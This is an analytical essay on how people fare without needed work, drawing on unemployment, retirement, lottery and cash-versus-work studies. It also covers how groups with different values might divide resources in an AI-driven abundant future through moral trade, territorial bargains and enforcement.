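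One study of mothers similarly found that their wellbeing depended mostly on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who were at home but wanted a job fared worst, even worse than those who had to work for the money but would rather have been at home. This evidence about personal control suggests that the doctor would mind less if she had chosen to give up her practice.

Unemployed people who reach retirement age complicate the explanation. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose significantly when they officially became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A study of several European countries found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age. These people had not found anything useful to do, and they had no more influence over society than before. They may have gained a little personal control if they no longer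 had to look for jobs, but the main change seems to have been that nobody expected them to have a job anymore.

Status is one of Jahoda's latent benefits, but here people regained it without working. Other findings also suggest that shame causes much of the harm. Across 29 studies, unemployment harmed wellbeing more in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work. In Britain, it harmed people less if their partner or many of their neighbours were also unemployed. So choice may explain less of the gap between retirees and the unemployed than Chan and colleagues suggest, though they also discuss norms at length. If shame is the main problem, it would ease in a society where hardly anyone worked, even if nobody had chosen to stop.

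### People who have money without needing a job

In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American studies, where those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. Winners who saw their jobs as central to their identity or found them rewarding were more likely to stay, and older winners were more likely to leave. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours.

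The winners used their money to gain personal control and mostly kept their efficacy. They may have kept their jobs for reasons other than efficacy, such as colleagues, routine and standing. Some may also have worried that the money would run out, since a few enormous prizes can raise the average far above what most people won. They also still had jobs to keep and knew that somebody wanted them at work, which the same winnings would not have bought them if machines had taken over those jobs.

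Financially dependent spouses find it harder to leave an unhappy marriage, but women with jobs are no more likely than others to leave a happy one. This is consistent with earnings making it possible for women to leave rather than making them want to, although some women may also take a job because they plan to leave. Dependence can also be costly later. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women gave up years of earnings to raise children. Men whose wives earn all the household's money also report more distress than men whose wives earn about half, though this may be due more to expectations of husbands than to a lack of control.

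The Gulf states tried something closer to abundance. In 2001, the public sector employed over 60% of working citizens in most of these states, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. Studies of Arab countries find that public employees are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. Young people in the Gulf often preferred waiting for a government job to taking a private one. But government jobs offered better pay, lighter work and more security, so the comparison cannot show whether the work itself benefited people.

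The Gulf is also the only case in the review that offers much evidence about people's say in collective decisions. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities, people objected, and the authorities often responded with more repression. These citizens had been content before the cuts, so satisfaction surveys would not have shown how little influence they had. This fits the argument that people who depend on a state's income have little to bargain with, although most of these states had given their citizens little say to begin with.

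Public jobs can do lasting good where the work is real. During the Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men in environmental conservation. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. Their pay did not rise in the short run, so an early evaluation would have missed the gain in earnings. But that gain would matter little in a society without jobs.

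### How much activity people need

Older people who volunteer tend to report greater satisfaction and purpose, and to have better physical and cognitive health. Some studies find these benefits with just one hour a week, and little added benefit beyond two. If that is right, an abundant society would need to find each person only an hour or two of useful activity a week, far less than a forty-hour job.

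Healthy and cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, which probably makes volunteering look more beneficial than it is. Researchers have tried to deal with this by following the same people for years, and in one case by asking a random group of retirees to volunteer. The benefits are greater for people who do a variety of things and for those who feel that others appreciate them. The second finding suggests that making a difference matters, or at least the sense of making one. For example, a volunteer who drives patients to hospital knows that the patients would otherwise have trouble getting there.

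People with hobbies tend to have better mental health and less physical and cognitive decline, especially if the hobbies involve exercise. Researchers who compared countries with different pension rules found that retiring early caused a significant drop in people's cognitive abilities, which is one of the clearer harms of retirement. Hobbies might help with this too, which is a point in favour of the post-work utopia of games, because a difficult game exercises the mind even if nobody needs the result.

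Caring for others has more mixed effects. Grandparents who babysit occasionally have better mental health than others, but those who raise their grandchildren are under more stress and feel worse overall, even though the children depend on them far more. Being needed is therefore not always good for people, and it is worst when they can't say no. A grandmother who has to raise her grandchildren has a great deal of efficacy but little personal control.

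### Trials that gave people work or cash

In their review, Chan and colleagues say little about how people respond to money and work separately, which matters a great deal for a future of abundance. They left out basic income trials because most participants still needed to work, and they do not discuss an experiment that gave some people a job and others the same amount of money.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether work matters to people beyond its wages, in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees may not legally work. Jahoda and others had studied the same question in Marienthal, an Austrian town where most people lost their jobs in the Depression. One woman there said she missed the factory for more than its wages: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

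The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods in the camps to three groups. For eight weeks, people in the first group worked about three days a week and earned 450 taka, or $5.30. The second group received the same amount just for answering a short weekly survey, and the third received 50 taka for the survey. The job took about two and a half hours a day. Workers walked round their neighbourhood four times a day and marked on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing. The researchers told them the information would help aid organisations provide services.

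An index combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and people's sense of control over their lives. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the third group. Cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance, even though the researchers estimated that the money at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week. Life satisfaction was the only component that rose about as much with cash as with work, so a study that measured only satisfaction would have found little difference between the two.

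After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered another week of work. About 70% of the workers were willing to do it without pay, and 55% were willing even when they could have earned 200 taka for answering a brief survey instead. That was about as much as the average refugee had in savings.

The results count against the simplest version of Fryer's account, especially since work increased people's sense of control more than money did. Fryer could reply that eight weeks of payments do not allow anyone to plan a future. The results don't fully support Jahoda either. To add structure, the researchers gave some workers a calendar showing all their working days, but it made no difference. Workers had only slightly more conversations than people who got cash, and the extra ones took place on their days off. Men ranked themselves higher within their families when they had a job, but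 lower when they received cash instead. With either a job or cash, women ranked themselves higher and became more confident that they should have a part in household decisions.

Status within the family therefore looks like a large part of the benefit, at least for men. Workers also felt worse with each day since they last worked, which suggests that doing the work mattered too. Hussam and colleagues offer these explanations cautiously because they could not vary most features of the job at random. They also warn against applying the results elsewhere. These refugees had fled mass killing, 78% screened positive for depression, and many had little else to do. Even so, a part-time job invented for an experiment helped them so much. It gave them at least a sense of efficacy, since they had been told that somebody would use what they wrote down.

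A much larger payment had a smaller effect in the United States. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month, about 40% of their household income, and the others received $50 a month. The larger payment lowered the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points and average working time by one to two hours a week. People spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the time they spent on childcare, exercise or improving themselves hardly changed.

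The recipients did not get better jobs, as some supporters of basic income had hoped. They became more interested in starting a business, but not significantly more likely to start one. The money gave them more personal control, since they could choose to work a bit less, move house or spend more, but their wellbeing improved only in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group.

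This will mildly disappoint anyone who expects people to spend their free time on music and learning, but one or two hours a week is too little to show what someone would do with forty. The participants also knew that the payments would end after three years, so giving up a career would have been risky. Such programmes don't always reduce employment, either. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that 30 randomised American trials raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

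### Satisfaction and purpose

Few of these studies asked whether people's lives had meaning. The answers could be quite different from those about satisfaction, since people in richer countries report more satisfaction but less meaning. Religion may explain why they report less meaning. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* cites research in which the link between wealth and less meaning disappeared once the researchers allowed for how religious people were. So wealth need not reduce meaning, but there is little evidence that it adds much.

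In 2024, the Japanese government began asking people how strongly they felt *ikigai*, a sense of having something to live for. Richer people reported slightly more of it, but income was linked much less strongly to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life had a far stronger link to ikigai than income did. People who already have a strong sense of purpose may be more willing to volunteer, so the survey can't show which comes first.

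Retirement causes a small drop in purpose on average, according to the research that Chan and colleagues collected. But poorer people, and those whose jobs were physically hard and gave them little freedom, often seem to find more purpose once they can stop working. A warehouse worker may therefore benefit from stopping work even if a doctor dreads it, and an average would hide that difference.

Mid-twentieth-century American housewives are the nearest historical case of people whose work was taken over by machines. According to Stevenson, washing machines and vacuum cleaners did not free them at first, because standards for housework rose. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, though much of it was no longer necessary. In 1963, the writer Betty Friedan had called their unhappiness "the problem that has no name". By the end of the century, the share of women in paid work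 had risen from under a third to 60%.

This looks like a loss of efficacy, since the women were busy and fairly comfortable but their effort mattered less. They had also lacked personal control all along, because laws and customs kept many of them out of other occupations, and we cannot separate the two causes from the historical evidence. Many of them found a remedy in jobs where somebody needed their work, but that remedy would not be available in the post-instrumental condition.

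### If nobody's work were needed

The people in these studies all live in societies that still run on human work, which probably makes their experience worse in some ways and better in others than it would be under abundance. Today's unemployed are poor compared with their neighbours and often ashamed of having no job. Abundance would remove the poverty, and the findings on norms suggest that much of the shame would go too if nearly everyone were in the same position, though that might take a long time. If half the population still had jobs during the transition, the other half could feel much as unemployed people do now.

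On the other hand, most of these people can still be useful. A retired nurse can look after a sick neighbour, and a volunteer can run a food bank. Retirees can also look back on decades of work that people needed, and many feel they have earned their rest. A generation that had never worked would have no such career to look back on. High satisfaction among pensioners is good evidence that people can do without a job, but few pensioners have had to live without efficacy, so it is poor evidence that people could do without that too.

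Each group is also unusual. The Danish men were steady workers and may have taken the loss of their jobs especially hard, while women and people with looser ties to work might have suffered less. Lottery winners all bought tickets, and may differ from people who don't. The American trial recruited people on low incomes, who are less likely than the doctor to have built their lives around a profession. These different groups broadly agree about the value of choice, which makes that finding more convincing than any single study could. But their agreement cannot show how people would fare without something that all the groups still have, such as the chance to help a person who needs it.

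The evidence is therefore strongest on personal control. It is weaker on efficacy, because researchers have rarely separated being useful from being busy, paid or respected. There is hardly any evidence on having a shared say in how society is run. A Danish pensioner and a Danish worker have the same vote, so comparing them cannot show what happens to people who lose their say altogether.

A trial could come closer than any of these studies to the conditions of a world that doesn't need human work. Researchers could repeat the refugee-camp experiment, perhaps with volunteers in a rich country, and truthfully tell half the workers that a computer was already collecting the same information more accurately. Both groups would have the same pay, hours, routine and colleagues, and would differ only in whether their work was needed. If both benefited equally, that would be evidence that people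 can do well even when their work makes no difference, at least for eight weeks.

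## How groups with different values could divide an abundant future

Most lottery winners keep their jobs but a few quit, and people would probably differ at least as much over how to live in a world that did not need their work. Some would let machines do everything. Some would want to live where people still grow the food and treat the sick. Others would care less about life on Earth than about using the energy of distant stars to create as much happiness as possible. No single plan would suit them all, but a rich enough society could perhaps give each group its own part of the future.

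### Why agreement may shrink as power grows

People with very different ideas of a good life agree on a lot today. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant. Someone who thinks a good life means getting what one wants favours health because sick people have to give up many of their plans. Someone who prizes agency favours it because sick people depend on others.

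People with different values who agree now would stop agreeing if technology became much more advanced. A hedonist might redesign life for pleasure until people felt steady bliss and hardly wanted anything in particular. That would leave few wants to satisfy, and someone who valued agency would object that the blissful people never decided or did anything. That person might prefer a life of hard choices and occasional failure, which the hedonist would consider needlessly unpleasant. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

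People also agree partly because they need one another's goodwill. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A community whose machines supplied everything it needed would have less reason to give way. Liberal values may have spread partly because societies that held them did better economically. If so, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the trend would continue once human labour had no economic value.

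AI could resolve some disagreements. Two people who argue about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about its effects, and a good enough forecaster could settle that. But people who made no mistakes might still start with different values and reflect on them in different ways. Even two hedonists could disagree about which experiences, in which kinds of minds, were the most pleasurable. Many people would also ignore an AI's advice. Someone might buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would give the money to strangers.

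This is a good reason not to count on everyone wanting the same future, though it matters less for people who never want to redesign life so thoroughly. Many would be content with a comfortable version of the life they know, and others could fairly easily reach a bargain with them because they want so little.

### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that people with different moral views can often both gain from a trade, just as people who want different things can. He calls this moral trade. In his example in *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes vegetarian food. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income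 to fight poverty. Both make a small sacrifice and think the world is better because of the deal.

Even people with opposing goals can benefit from a trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the gifts would roughly cancel out, both prefer to send the money to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thought their own side's campaigners were twice as effective as the other's, each would see the two gifts as worth a net $500 to their own cause. They should still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam, as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

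A deal has to leave both sides better off than no deal, so the outcome depends on what each side could do alone as well as what it wants. Suppose two friends would achieve more by working on one cause together, but each would rather work alone on her own cause than join the other's. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin to choose the cause, or that the friend whose cause they choose could give some money to the other friend's cause.

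People have made few such trades so far. Before the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones so they could swap votes. The swaps gave Gore votes where they might decide the result without reducing Nader's national share, which had to reach 5% to earn him public funding. In 2012 another site planned to match Republican donations against Democratic ones and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of legal doubts.

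Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria cannot watch what Paul eats, and neither of them knows whether he would have given up meat anyway. They could each deposit money that they would lose by breaking the deal, but this would not show whether Paul would have given up meat without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts reliable and to find deals that people would otherwise miss, so moral trade could become much more common.

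### One near region and 999 far ones

Some reasons for trading would fade as AI improved. Investors often trade because they disagree about the future, and they would do so less if they all had excellent forecasts. But people would still have different tastes. Some might want habitable planets, and others might want to preserve the most beautiful parts of space. Some might care most about the solar system or about helping people alive now, while others might not mind where or when they received their share. Some might accept a claim on a distant galaxy that aliens could already have settled, while others might want a safer one.

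The gains from trade depend heavily on whether people's values are bounded or linear. Someone who wants to live in a quiet town that governs itself has bounded values, because a second galaxy would add nothing to her life there. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible has linear values, because twice as many galaxies could hold twice as many happy people.

Suppose there is 1 unit of resources near Earth and 999 units far away, and two groups each control half of both. Group A wants only a self-governed region near Earth, so its score is its share of the near unit. Group B values every unit equally, so its score is its share of all 1,000 units.

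| Division | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A takes the near unit, B takes the far ones | 1 | 0.999 |
| The same, if A also valued every unit equally | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the second row, A gives up 499.5 far units it had no use for and receives half a near unit, so both groups get almost everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a larger version, in which people with ordinary ideas of utopia take the Milky Way and utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies.

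A would not have to give up so much, because B would gain from any deal that gave it more than half a far unit for its half of the near unit. If A kept 99 far units in case its grandchildren wanted them, it would still score 1, and B would score 0.9.

The trade would also work if A were much smaller. If A controlled only 1% of all resources, it could offer its 9.99 far units for the 0.99 near units it lacked, leaving B 9 units ahead. The trade works as long as everything A holds is worth more to B than the near unit is, so here A needs just over a thousandth of all resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could probably buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much.

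### When both groups want everything

In the third row of the table, A also has linear values but wants the resources for another purpose. A would be foolish to accept the near unit in exchange for everything else, and since each group values every unit equally, no swap would benefit both. The groups could still gain from a hybrid good, one that satisfies both views at once. For example, hedonists want people to be happy and others may mainly want them to be wise, so the two groups might build a society whose members are both.

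Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why the gains from hybrid goods, which are valuable on more than one moral view, would be limited. If a hedonist and a lover of freedom each had a galaxy, and both galaxies held societies that were nearly perfect on both views, each person would have almost two ideal galaxies instead of one. So with two traders, a hybrid good can at most double what each gets. If the shared society were less than half as good as each person's own ideal, both would do better by using their own galaxy for their own ideal. A hundredfold gain would require something almost ideal on a hundred different views.

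Groups with similar values may find it especially hard to trade. Two groups that think worship is the most important thing in life, but worship different gods, want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Either could more easily make a deal with environmentalists.

Members of a large population could gain a lot by cooperating if they shared even one weak value. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each would most like to fill it with copies of himself. Each also cares about filling galaxies with happy civilisations, wherever they are, but only a thousandth as much. Acting alone, each person would make copies. If they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies he valued a thousandth as much as one filled with his copies, so he would be a thousand times better off. With fewer than a thousand people, the agreement would not be worth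 making.

In principle, people could support agency in the same way. Many people who would never want to live in a village without AI might still be glad that such villages existed. But each person would rather let the others pay. If people shared the cost through voluntary contracts, some might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the villages, so that nobody could expect them to contribute. The essay concludes that governments with the power to tax are still the best solution, ideally ones in which many people share power.

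How often linear values would clash depends on what very rich people come to want. Once they have satisfied their bounded wants, they will spend the rest on whatever they still value, and some optimists expect this to be the good of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse are doubtful. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, yet they give away only about $50 billion a year. Their successors might collect galaxies, build shrines to themselves or try to own more than a rival. That would be a bad outcome by utilitarian standards, but it would hardly affect group A as long as nobody built the shrines in its region.

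### Why abundance could make cooperation pay

People trade only if they cannot easily take what they want. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of technology, argues that abundance would make taking it less attractive. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He developed his answer in a later article with the same title. Two rivals dividing a fixed amount can gain only at each other's expense, but if the total is about to grow a thousandfold, both can become enormously richer, and neither has much reason to risk that for a larger share.

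Drexler assumes that each doubling of a person's resources is worth about the same to them. The table applies this assumption to two rivals who each have half of all resources today. Each can accept half of the larger future total or try to seize 90% of it. A rival that tries and fails is left with only what it has today.

| Growth in total resources | Doublings from an equal share | Doublings from a 90% share | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
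|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8% |

A failed attempt could easily leave the rival worse off than today, which would make even an 8% risk too high. Drexler adds that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, so the last 0.8 of a doubling may be worth very little to them.

The argument is much weaker for people with linear values, who value every unit of resources equally. A rival with such values would accept a risk of up to 44% after the same thousandfold growth. Abundance also does less to calm people who want to outrank others, and Drexler concedes that the wish for power over other people remains a problem. That wish matters most for people's control over their own lives, since someone who enjoys ruling others will not leave them alone just because he is rich.

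Rivals may also have to make their deal early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines the United States and China before either has won a decisive lead in AI. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with just 1. If each doubling matters equally to them, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should gladly agree to take 5,000 each. Once one of them knows it will win, it no longer has a selfish reason to share. A country with linear values, meaning that it values every additional unit equally, would have little reason to share even at the start, because the gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average.

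### Stratified Utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay by Cleo Nardo, applies the idea of near and far regions to the whole reachable universe. Nardo calls familiar human aims "mundane" and large-scale ones "exotic", and thinks most people have both. Nardo, for example, wants to go to parties at weekends and raise children, and also wants to maximise total wellbeing. Mundane aims mostly concern places near Earth and the fairly near future, while exotic aims can be pursued in galaxies that nobody will reach for billions of years. So people could pursue their mundane aims near Earth and their exotic aims far away.

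Nardo pictures the result as nested shells around the Earth. The innermost is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still have ordinary jobs. In the shells further out, people live for centuries, then have material abundance, then redesign their bodies, then live in simulated worlds. The outermost shells might contain vast numbers of tiny, blissful minds, or matter with no one there to enjoy it, arranged for some purpose nobody today could understand.

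In Nardo's calculation, each side values its favourite kind of resource 100 times as much as the other kind. Dividing both kinds equally gives each side 50.5 points, while giving each side all of its favourite kind gives each 100. Nardo thinks markets or negotiations could lead to this second division, and that even a war might, if each side fought hardest for what it most wanted. A commenter on the essay replied that the winner of a war would probably take everything.

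The arrangement needs four things to go right, and Nardo gives each a rough probability. Resources must go to the people who value them most (75%). When the division happens, people with mundane and exotic aims must have comparable influence (50%) and must still want different resources (45%). The division must then last (30%). The product is about 5%. A self-governed region near Earth might be more likely than the whole arrangement, because in a market its supporters would need only enough to buy the region, not half of all influence.

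Nardo is less confident that people would keep wanting different resources. People could end up pursuing distant galaxies because they were competing for status or had told an AI to make as much money as possible. They might also stop caring about particular places after talking at length with a superintelligent AI. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) adds that ordinary people may want much more than they realise. Extra years of life may remain worth having long after extra rooms in a mansion become pointless, and someone with a thousand galaxies could power her mind for about a thousand times as long as someone with one. If group A's members wanted to live as long as physically possible, their values would be much closer to linear, and they would regret selling their far units.

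Several groups may also want the same place. Some people would grieve if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would grieve if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Giving either group distant galaxies would not settle the conflict. If two groups in the example each wanted the whole near unit, their scores could add up to no more than 1. This problem is likely to be worst on Earth, because everyone's history took place there.

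People may also mind what others do far away. A commenter asked how someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering could compromise with someone who sees life under AI management as torture. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they would mostly want the distant resources, but had no good answer for someone who could not accept any suffering on Earth. Even a mild objection could make the trade a net loss. If group A lost 0.002 points for every far unit that B used, it would gain 0.5 points from the trade and lose about 1.

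Nardo would also stop information from flowing inwards, so that people in the inner shells did not know about the outer ones. Otherwise their own concerns might seem trivial to them, or someone from outside might talk them into different values. When they died, they could move outwards if they would have agreed to it after reflection. Keeping the outer shells secret might protect the meaning of ordinary life, but it would give people less control over their own lives, because they could not choose ways of living they had never heard of.

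### What a small group would need

Personal control looks cheap because it takes so few resources. To run her own life, the doctor needs a secure income, a home, some real alternatives and protection from people who would like to choose for her. If she wants to practise medicine among people who prefer a human doctor, she also needs a town of like-minded neighbours, but she does not need a galaxy. In the example, giving A its whole region leaves B with 99.9% of its ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society should set aside a small share of all resources for people whose values are easy to satisfy, since it would cost everyone else so little. (A self-governed region might still treat its own members badly, which is one reason for a right to leave it.)

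However, others may not provide something just because they would lose little by doing so. The small group needs to own something, or to have rights that others respect, at the time of the division. Otherwise, B has no reason to give it the near unit, which is as useful to B as any other unit. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies, on the grounds that today's property rights are unlikely to survive the upheaval caused by advanced AI. People whose labour nobody needs would be especially vulnerable, since they would have little else to bargain with.

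A fair division might not last if people can sell their shares. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2040, a scenario in which people receive claims on space resources and can sell them. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group moved its method for auctioning galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because it feared putting off readers in Washington. *Contra AI 2040* compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and sold most of them cheaply, and a few people gained control. It proposes banning people from selling their share, just as they are banned from selling themselves into slavery.

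A complete ban would also stop group A from swapping far units for the near region. A better rule might let people exchange only part of their share, as A does when it keeps 99 far units for its grandchildren. The same essay suggests allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leaving the rest for later generations, which would also give people time to find out what they wanted.

The small group needs political protection as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will share the group's values. A majority of voters could ban a way of life that mattered little to them but a great deal to the people who lived it. For instance, the rest of the country might outlaw human doctors as unsafe, even if one town wanted to keep them. Others could also use threats to force the group to give up what it had gained.

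Finally, somebody has to enforce the deal. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl, on Earth, who agrees to run something that Andy values if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out. A division of territory is easier to check, because A would notice an invasion of its region. But B would then be 999 times richer than A, so A would be safe only if a small region could defend itself against a much stronger neighbour or someone else protected it.

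The essay proposes putting a superintelligent guardian, stronger than any of the inhabitants, in every inhabited star system. The guardian would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's property, creating suffering on an enormous scale or destroying the universe, and would otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. People who had moved to the near region to get away from powerful machines would therefore have to trust one to protect their freedom. To enforce the code, the guardian might have to monitor every large factory. The essay accepts that this surveillance would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy, and says its authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only the code.

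## Which kinds of agency a compromise can and cannot protect

Suppose the doctor's town gets its region near Earth and every other group keeps the bargain. Nobody outside can tell her where to live or whether to see a human doctor, so she has personal control, and the other groups give up almost nothing to let her have it. But dividing territory does not determine whether her work still matters to anyone, or whether she has any influence over where humanity is going.

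### Personal control

Many communities can protect their members' personal control at the same time, because one town's way of life need not limit another's. Robert Nozick built on this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He thought no single society could suit everyone, so he proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people found, join and leave communities as they like. A minimal state stops communities from invading one another and protects each person's right to leave. Within those limits, a community can be as strict as its members want, and could ban private property or machines.

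In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader works out which wishes such a framework can satisfy. In principle, everyone could live in the kind of community they like best. But wishes about other people's communities, or about the framework itself, conflict. A missionary who wants the whole world to share his faith can live in a devout town, but he will not be fully satisfied while anyone outside it disagrees. It is therefore much easier to let everyone choose their own community than to give everyone a say in the rules that govern all communities.

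The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a more detailed version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged. A wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, strict libertarians another, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave out open boxes of doughnuts. A united government, UniGov, prevents wars and stops communities from polluting one another. It also enforces each community's limits on what outsiders may broadcast to it.

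A 2026 survey on the EA Forum, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, classes ideas like these as liberal pluralist and compares them with four other kinds of hopeful future. In the first, abundance makes cooperation worthwhile, as Drexler expects. In the second, humanity delays permanent decisions until it knows more. In the third, people accept a limited part of the universe in a deal with their AI successors. In the fourth, AI works out what people would want after reflection and brings it about. Liberal pluralists deny that anyone, however wise, has the authority to impose values on others. The survey favours their view, partly because nobody could reliably check an AI's claim to have found the correct values, and a mistake that had spread across the universe could not be undone.

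### Efficacy

Efficacy requires tasks that machines don't do, so someone has to restrict the machines. The doctor's town could ban medical AI within its borders. Her patients would depend on her again, and some would live only because of her, but others would die whom a machine could have saved. If a machine across the border could treat anyone within an hour, frightened patients who were free to leave would go there. The doctor would keep the patients who preferred her and those whose complaints were not worth the trip. To make the others depend on her, the town would have to stop them from seeking treatment elsewhere.

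Nozick thought a community could require members to follow its rules while they stayed, as a commune might insist on equal sharing. It could also ask newcomers to sign a contract promising to stay. Bader finds a conflict here. Nozick's account of individual rights allows a community to hold someone to such a contract by force. But under his argument for the framework, this is coercion, since a person kept in a community she no longer likes is not living in her utopia. A town that wanted its doctor to be indispensable would face the same conflict, because her patients would not have to rely on her if they were free to leave.

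The doctor's own freedom would also be at risk. Bader describes a community that would collapse without one particular member, so forcing her to stay would give everyone else the life they wanted. A village's only surgeon is in roughly that position, because the need she wanted people to have for her also gives them a motive to keep her there.

Discovery requires the neighbours to hold back too. If their machines prove every theorem, the town's mathematicians cannot be first, even if the town has no computers. The neighbours could agree to leave some branches of mathematics alone, though the town would find this hard to check. Or the town could keep out news of the results with a rule like UniGov's. Its mathematicians would work without knowing the answers but would suspect that they existed, much like Suits's crossword solver who refuses to look at the solution. This would be much worse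 for medical research, because people would suffer for lack of a drug their neighbours already had.

When people want help from a particular person, that person's efficacy doesn't depend on a treaty. A couple who want their friend to write the wedding speech can have that in any community, even one where machines write better speeches. A compromise would therefore protect the doctor's friendships more easily than her medical practice.

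### A shared say

The example with one near unit of resources and 999 far ones shows how a wish for a shared say affects a bargain. Groups A and B each control half of both kinds, and B values every unit equally. Until now, A cared only about the near region. Suppose its members also want a part in deciding what happens far away, where most of humanity's descendants may live. They give weight w to their share of control over the far resources and 1 − w to their share of the near region, so

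A's score = (1 − w) × near share + w × far share

Without a deal, both shares are one half and A scores 0.5, whatever w is. If the groups separate completely, A controls all of the near region and none of the far region, so it scores 1 − w. A rejects full separation if w is more than 0.5. To get A to agree, B must leave it a far share of at least (w − 0.5)/w, which brings A's score to 0.5. B keeps the rest of the far region, so its best score is about 0.5/w.

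| Weight A gives to far control (w) | Smallest far share A accepts | B's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

B starts with a score of 0.5. The trade almost doubles that score when A cares only about the near region, but it adds only about 0.06 at w = 0.9 and nothing at w = 1. Control over the far resources is scarce in the same way as ownership of the biggest yacht.

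The calculation assumes that both groups start with equal power, keep what they have if the talks fail, and honour any deal. It treats A as a single person with a single value of w. It also assumes that the value of control is proportional to the share held, so a 44% share is worth 44% as much as complete control.

That last assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the groups governed the far resources together by majority vote, a group with 44% of the votes might lose every time. But A's members might care about only a few questions, such as whether anyone may create minds that suffer. A veto on those questions could give them most of what they wanted while B used nearly all the far resources. Groups that want a shared say would therefore often do better to bargain over common rules than over territory.

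Equal power matters even more. Suppose A controls only 1% of all resources and w is 0.9. A scores 0.01 without a deal and 0.1 with full separation, so it accepts separation, and B doesn't have to offer it any of the far resources. A is ten times better off by its own standards, but it has given up any say over the far resources, which it cared about most. Voluntary bargaining protects a shared say only for groups that already have considerable power.

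A small community can still give its members more say over their own affairs. In a town of 1,000 adults, the doctor has one vote in 1,000 on how the hospital should run, far more influence than she would have as one voter among billions. In return, she gives up her vote on everything beyond the town. She might gain from this if she only wanted to influence her own society, but she would lose if she cares where humanity is going.

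### Who protects the right to leave

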